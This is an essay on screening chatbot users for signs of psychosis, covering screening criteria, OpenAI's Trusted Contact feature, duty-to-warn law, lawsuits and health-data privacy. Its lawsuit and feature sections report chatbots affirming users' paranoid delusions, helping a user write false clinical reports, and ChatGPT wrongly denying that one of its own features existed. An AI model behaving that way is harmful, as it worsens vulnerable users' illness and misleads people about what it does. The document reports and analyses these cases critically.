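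These results are reassuring for clinics, where patients already have symptoms that others notice. They are little help in judging the harm to a novelist whom software has wrongly flagged, because that person has no symptoms to be ashamed of and all the harm would come from the label. The survey also took place too soon after the news to pick up lasting effects. Secrecy is a worry because stigma can put people off seeking help. *I Didn't Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out to Anyone* cites a study of young people at risk of psychosis or bipolar disorder in which those more stressed by stigma had more negative views of seeking help.

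The label can also lead to medication. In an American trial listed by Davies and colleagues, 11% of the high-risk participants had already taken antipsychotics when they joined. About four in five people at high risk will not become psychotic within two years, so most who take these drugs as a precaution have no psychosis to prevent in that period. They can still gain weight, a side effect serious enough that, under the German guideline, doctors should now act once a patient with schizophrenia has gained 3%.

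### Ten tests for a screening programme

Health authorities still judge screening programmes by ten criteria that Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. Screening people for psychosis based on their chatbot use does badly on most of them.

| Criterion | Screening by chatbot use |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Met: severe mental disorders often shorten lives by 10 to 15 years |
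| An accepted treatment exists | Met for psychosis; in dispute for people at high risk |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Not met: each interview takes a specialist several hours, and few future patients ever see one |
| The illness has a recognisable early stage | Partly met: about 78% of patients had a prodrome, but clinicians can be sure of it only afterwards |
| A suitable test exists | Not met: nearly everyone whom heavy use would flag will stay well |
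| The public accepts the test | Unknown, and doubtful when so many young people keep these conversations secret |
| Doctors understand how the illness develops | Partly met in high-risk clinics; not met for heavy users who have never asked for help |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Met after a clinical interview; not met after an alert from software |
| The cost is reasonable | Not met: nearly 1,500 courses of therapy for each case prevented, on generous assumptions |
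| Screening continues over time | Easy to meet, though what counts as heavy use would keep changing |

The list is stricter than necessary for a company that only wants to show a worried user a phone number, but it applies in full once an alert leads to interviews, labels or treatment.

Chatbot use would be a more informative sign among people who have already asked for help. Minichino and colleagues cite a review in which 19.2% of people in clinical samples had high-risk features, compared with 1.7% of the general population. Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend screening within mental health services, and cite follow-ups at 18 and 48 months in which preventive treatment for people at high risk saved money. Asking about chatbots would add only a minute to that screening.

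### What cutting down would do

Doctors and families can also act on the chatbot use itself, and the likely result depends on why the person uses the chatbot so much.

If heavy chatbot use is only an early symptom, cutting it down leaves the illness as it was and could even delay treatment. A family that takes away a phone and sees the chatting stop may decide that the trouble is over.

If the chatbot aggravates the illness, cutting down should help. A limit that lowered the yearly transition rate from 15% to 10%, as in the hypothetical trial of reduced chatbot use, would prevent one case for every 20 people, about as many as CBT may prevent and at far lower cost. To work, the limit would have to remove whatever causes the harm. A limit on daytime hours would achieve little if the damage came from lost sleep, and shorter conversations with a chatbot that confirms every suspicion might still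 be harmful.

If sleeplessness causes both the heavy chatbot use and the illness, limiting chatbot use helps only if the person then sleeps, so treating the sleeplessness directly makes more sense. A British trial of a sleep therapy for young people at high risk of psychosis did not show that the therapy prevents it, but with 40 participants the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

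In the rare cases where a chatbot makes a healthy person ill, stopping chatbot use early enough would prevent the illness. Stopping later might not reverse it, because a delusion can outlast the conversations that encouraged it. Ms A, the patient who believed she could reach her dead brother, became deluded about him again after a chatbot had largely stopped encouraging her.

Whichever explanation is right, an isolated person who gives up a chatbot may lose their only confidant. Giving up AI slightly eased loneliness in the trial by Zhao's team, but the trial probably didn't include such people. The 13-year-old who called her chatbot a replacement friend needed a friend as well as a limit on her chatbot use.

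How a chatbot suggests a break may matter too. In the 30-day experiment, Sterna and colleagues rated how much emotional support each model gave once it had recognised the user's messages as signs of illness. Of the three models that urged a break on most days, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 offered almost no comfort, while Claude Opus 4.5 offered plenty. The raters agreed poorly about emotional support, so the differences are rough, but suggesting a break while offering comfort seems safest for someone with nobody else to talk to. Clinicians could do something similar by limiting night-time use first and arranging regular calls from a person before reducing the rest.

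## Duties to act on a warning and the cost to privacy

The possible responses to a warning differ mainly in who finds out. A chatbot can suggest a break without involving anyone else, but a lonely person who cuts down on chatbot use needs someone to call, and that contact must first learn that there is a problem.

| Response | Who learns of the concern | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler, more sceptical answer | Nobody | A novelist gets a dull reply |
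| A suggestion to rest or see a doctor | The user | Annoyance |
| A clinician asks about chatbot use | The clinician | A minute of an appointment |
| An alert to a chosen person | Someone the user picked | An awkward phone call and a lost secret |
| An alert to a parent | The parent | A quarrel, or danger in a violent home |
| A report to the authorities | Police or emergency services | Officers at the door, and perhaps a forced trip to hospital |

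Even with very accurate software, most warnings would be wrong, so a company can only apply a response to everyone it flags if a well person could easily disregard it.

### Responses that stay private

A gentle answer in the chat intrudes least on the user's privacy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who, after two nights without sleep, says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might take this as playful and reinforce it, and said it was changing GPT-5 to explain that sleep loss is dangerous and to recommend rest. The company can do this without telling anyone else or recording why the chatbot gave that answer.

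A chatbot may be able to suggest rest without making a judgement about the user. ChatGPT prompts people to take a break during very long sessions, which only requires timing the session. The prompt reaches both students preparing for an exam and people becoming manic, and either can dismiss it.

A suggestion to seek help is also easy to ignore. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, but not to her human therapist, her parents or her best friend. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, and nobody knows whether she called it before she died in February 2025, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

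Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors who see a new psychosis, mania or marked change in behaviour to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. They would ask which services the person uses, at what hours, and how much sleep they lose to it. They would also ask whether the person has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, whether it has influenced important decisions, and how the person copes without it. With the patient's consent, they would read transcripts. Asking directly lets the patient decide how much to reveal, and the clinician can distinguish heavy use during exam week from mania by asking a few more questions.

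### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer ChatGPT users a way to involve someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. Nothing happens unless the user does this.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
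3. Software monitors conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger. When it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

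The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Trusted Contact covers self-harm but not psychosis. Someone who tells ChatGPT that the neighbours are sending signals, or that sleep is no longer necessary, would not set off an alert unless self-harm also came up. OpenAI could extend the feature, but two parts of its design would work badly for psychosis. ChatGPT tells users that their contact may get a message, which might lead a suicidal user to call that friend first, but a user who already suspects a plot might take the warning as proof of it. Users can also delete the contact in a few seconds, including those who have begun to distrust their family.

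The feature would suit people who have already had an episode and are now well. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A person with bipolar disorder might want the same, with lost sleep as the trigger.

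Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. As of September 2026, the NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked, ChatGPT said that it could not see such a feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only when pressed. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

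### Parents and police

OpenAI also alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it finds signs of acute distress. But a teenager can be ill without being in distress. The 13-year-old in London who came to believe she had supernatural powers might have seemed delighted in her messages for weeks. An alert about her long sessions at night could have reached her parents before they found the messages, without disclosing what she had written.

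Parents are the natural people to alert about a child, but some children confide in a chatbot because of their parents, and a company cannot easily identify these cases. An alert can also fail to arrive, as Chakarian's report on ChatGPT's teen safeguards described.

Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone, and could refer a case to the police if the threat was serious and imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Psychosis fits neither category, since most people who become psychotic are not planning to harm themselves or anyone else. But a delusional message about a dangerous neighbour can read like a threat, so a stricter reporting rule would probably send more police to the homes of frightened, ill people.

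### Why the therapists' rule does not fit a company

American law does not usually oblige people to warn a stranger that someone else intends to harm them. Therapists are an exception because of a 1969 murder in Berkeley. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

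In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. Other states have since adopted versions of the rule, some of which permit a warning but do not require one.

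The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company has not examined its users, often does not know who they are, and has no professional standard for what it should have noticed. It also cannot change a treatment or arrange a hospital bed.

Applying the duty to warn to companies would do little for people with psychosis, because the duty protects other people from the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a patient's risk of suicide. The duty would also not cover a patient who has stopped sleeping and believes he has solved physics.

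### Lawsuits over messages that a company had flagged

Families who sue chatbot companies have mostly relied on negligence and product liability law. The best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's own systems recorded his worsening crisis. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, often past 2 a.m.

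According to the complaint, OpenAI never stopped a conversation with the boy, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. If the figures are right, a simple weekly count compared with his own earlier weeks would have shown the change. The complaint also contains evidence that detection can be unreliable. The family cites OpenAI's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy for its self-harm detector, yet the last photograph the boy uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0%.

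OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). By December 2026, the case was one of 33 lawsuits that Judge Ethan Schulman was coordinating in San Francisco. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

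When a mother sued Character.AI in Florida, the company made the same argument and added that she had not identified any legal duty, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The judge let most of the case proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided it.

Several suits involve delusions. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT affirmed her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). A Californian with bipolar disorder claims that missing safeguards in ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and towards a suicide attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

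In the lawsuit most relevant to early warning, an anonymous woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She also alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account and that employees then restored it. If she can prove that, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no warning. But a court would still have to decide what the company should have done next and whom it should have told.

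### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the police. The company has said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. Seven families sued in April (Michigan Public, 2026), and the province and the local school board sued on 21 September. According to Parminder Kumar Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), no court has ever applied the duty at the centre of the province's case to an AI company.

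The province also wants to see the shooter's chat history, which its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and by the end of October OpenAI was contesting the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

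OpenAI is defending a similar case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow argues that the right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

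These cases are about violence, but they will affect people with psychosis. A company that faces several lawsuits after eight deaths, over one account it did not report, has a strong reason to report more accounts. Most of the extra reports will concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. A police visit may confirm a paranoid person's delusion and can end in injury. About one in five people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, by the *Washington Post*'s count.

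### What the chatbot laws require

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep people company through humanlike conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

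New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to a crisis service. It also requires reminding users, including adults, every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law mentions psychosis or mania, or requires an alert to a contact, a parent or the police. Both define a companion chatbot by its social behaviour, so a company can dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as one. The three-hour reminders may be the most useful part for someone becoming manic, because they depend only on elapsed time and would interrupt an all-night session several times.

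State prosecutors have gone further, using ordinary consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful and, among other things, encouraged paranoia and delusions. Some of the suits also object to the company's collection of children's data. The states therefore want OpenAI to notice more about its users while collecting less information about them, which is hard to do.

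### Could a duty to act discourage looking?

Checking users for signs of illness creates a record that lawyers will quote in court, such as 377 flagged messages or an account flagged eight months before a shooting. A company that never checks can say that it did not know. If liability depends on what a company knew, its safest legal course is to check less, delete the results sooner, or report every flagged user and leave the police to decide which cases matter.

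Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what a company should have known. The *Tarasoff* rule already works this way, so a therapist who misses an obvious danger can still be liable. Legislators can require detection, as New York has done for suicidal thoughts, so that a company gains nothing by not looking. They can also protect those who respond sensibly, as California does by shielding therapists from liability once they have made reasonable efforts to warn the intended victim and the police.

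These replies are convincing for suicide, because a law already requires companies to look for signs of risk and a crisis referral is an accepted response. They are much weaker for psychosis. No law requires companies to detect it, and there is no agreement on what a reasonable company would do after finding signs of it. A court also could not easily decide what a company should have known from a user's messages, since a novelist might write the same things. A duty to act on signs of psychosis would probably lead companies to stop looking for them. It would be better to test whether any response helps before making one compulsory.

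### A guess about illness is health data

When a user writes about receiving signals from the neighbours and software labels the user "possible psychosis", the company holds new information about that person's health. The person never provided this information and may not know it exists.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the ban on processing sensitive data also covers information that a company infers, and in a 2023 case about Meta it added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct. A false alarm about a user's mental health is therefore health data too. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which a company can obtain for a feature that people switch on, but not so easily for screening everyone. An exception for saving lives applies only if the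 person is physically or legally unable to consent. British law is less strict, because it also allows some processing without consent to protect people at risk.

The main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. It does not usually cover what a person tells a chatbot at home. If a patient prints that conversation and gives it to a psychiatrist, HIPAA protects the psychiatrist's copy but not the company's. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that break their own privacy promises. In 2023 it made BetterHelp, an online therapy service, pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers. But the agency acts after a violation, and it relies partly on what the company promised.

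Washington State has come closest to closing the gap with its My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect more of this data than is necessary for the service a person asked for, and individuals can sue. OpenAI might argue that safety monitoring is part of the service and so doesn't need consent. Most Americans live in states without a law this specific.

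### Who might read it

The company's own staff are the first to read the chats. Human review makes alerts more accurate, but it also means that strangers read people's most private conversations. The more accurate a company wants its alerts to be, the more chats from healthy people its staff have to read. Those people would include a widow who writes to her late husband every night, a churchgoer who hears God's voice in prayer, and an author working on a thriller about surveillance. The widow and the churchgoer might reasonably feel insulted as well as exposed. Ms A's belief that she was in touch with the dead brought her to hospital, but many healthy people feel the presence of someone they have lost.

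A flag might also reach insurers or employers. American health insurers cannot charge people more because of an illness, but sellers of life and disability insurance can generally ask about mental health. Employers cannot legally discriminate against people they regard as disabled, but an employer that pays for a workplace chatbot may be able to read what its staff typed into it. There seems to be no public case of an insurer or employer using a psychosis flag, probably because few such flags exist outside the chatbot companies.

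A more immediate worry is that chats could be used in court. A parent in a custody battle, for example, could demand the other parent's chat history, including any warning flags. American federal courts treat conversations with a therapist as privileged but not those with a chatbot, a gap that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged in 2025. That year, a New York court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's resistance in British Columbia shows that a company may fight such demands, but users cannot count on it.

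Deleting flags quickly would limit all these uses but would make it harder to learn from mistakes. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure logs could help investigators review a chatbot's part in a harmful act, as a flight recorder does after a crash. They accept that privacy limits how far this can go.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

Two earlier schemes ran into these problems. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, released the app Samaritans Radar. Subscribers let it monitor the Twitter accounts they followed. If someone posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", the app emailed the subscriber a link to the post.

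The app scanned people's posts without their knowledge or consent. The tweets were public, but their authors had not expected software to sort them by mood. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could subscribe and learn when a victim was at their lowest. Many objectors had mental health problems, and some said they would post less. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good. Britain's data protection regulator concluded that the app had probably not complied with the law.

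Trusted Contact reverses the app's worst feature, because users choose who is told about their messages. Letting relatives sign up for alerts about an adult's chatbot use would repeat the charity's mistake.

Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts in 2017. Staff reviewed the flagged posts and could ask local police to visit the user. By late 2018 the company had counted about 3,500 such visits in a year. Facebook did not use the software in the European Union because of privacy laws there, and users elsewhere could not opt out.

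The scheme probably saved lives, but outsiders could not tell how many because Facebook did not publish how often its alerts were right. The *New York Times* described an Ohio case in which a woman denied having suicidal thoughts and an officer told her she would go to hospital either willingly or with the police. In 2019 Ian Barnett and John Torous, the psychiatrist who later helped to classify chatbot cases, argued in a medical journal that Facebook was in effect practising public health. They said it should meet the same standards of consent and openness as medicine, but nobody required it to. A chatbot company that screened for psychosis would be attempting a harder diagnosis from more intimate material.

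### What happens if people confide less

The main objection to the *Tarasoff* ruling at the time was that it weakened confidentiality. One dissenting judge predicted that patients would avoid treatment or withhold information from their therapists, and that more people would be hurt. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing American states before and after they adopted such rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. The figure is uncertain because states differ in many other ways and Edwards could not observe what patients told their therapists, but it suggests that a rule meant to protect people can put them at greater risk.

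The risk of being reported may deter chatbot users more, because many of them use chatbots to avoid telling anyone. Among young Americans who had asked one for help with their feelings, 63% had told nobody. If they learned that software might report them, some would talk to a friend or doctor instead, which would be a gain. Others would confide in no one or switch to a chatbot that ran on their own computer without safeguards. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it, because they often believe they are a burden to others.

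The opposite risk is that the chatbot's privacy keeps people from getting help. Rottenberg's mother believes confiding in the chatbot Harry stopped her daughter from opening up to anyone else. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and for psychosis there isn't even an estimate.

### Choosing who watches

A check that runs on the user's own phone would be the least intrusive. The phone could count the minutes spent in every chatbot app, both in total and between midnight and six, and warn the owner when the pattern differs from their usual month. This would cover all chatbots, whereas each company can see the use of only its own. Nobody would read the conversations, and no guess about the person's health would leave the phone. But someone in the early stages of mania feels wonderful and will probably dismiss the warning. Researchers would also need volunteers to share their data to learn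 how often the warnings were right.

Alerting a contact the user has chosen solves part of that problem, because the contact has not lost their judgement. For people who have had an earlier episode, the alert could depend only on hours of use and sleep, and the user could agree in advance that removing the contact would take a few days. That delay would protect a user who suddenly turned against a trusted sister, but it would also stop a user from immediately removing a contact who had become abusive. Only the user can weigh those risks, while they are well.

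A clinician can learn the most from chatbot logs by reviewing them with the patient. After an episode, the two could look for what changed in the preceding weeks and agree on what to do if those changes recur. Logs can run to tens of thousands of messages, so they would need software to find the relevant dates. In a joint review, the patient's consent is clear, the clinic's copy is protected, and the clinician can ask about innocent explanations.

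Giving the same job to an unsupervised chatbot would lose most of these advantages. Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, suggest that a chatbot could monitor patients after a psychotic episode and call in health workers when needed, but they also describe a hypothetical failure. A man named Nico leaves hospital and comes to rely on a chatbot, whose untested monitoring raises no alarm as he gets worse. An outside company holds what he tells it, and his care team cannot see it.

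All three approaches miss people who have no diagnosis, no clinician and no reason to sign up for anything. This is a serious gap, because most patients with chatbot-linked psychosis at Vanderbilt were in their first episode. Company-wide monitoring is the only approach that could fill it. A company can fill part of the gap without identifying anyone or storing a judgement about any user's health. Its chatbot can question strange beliefs, prompt everyone to rest during long sessions, and suggest a doctor when a user seems unwell. Human reviewers should read a conversation without prior consent only if it suggests an immediate danger to life.

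People in a first episode would then get a more sceptical chatbot and some advice, but nobody would phone them. Some would come to harm that an alert might have prevented. But to send those alerts, a company would also have to flag millions of well people every week.
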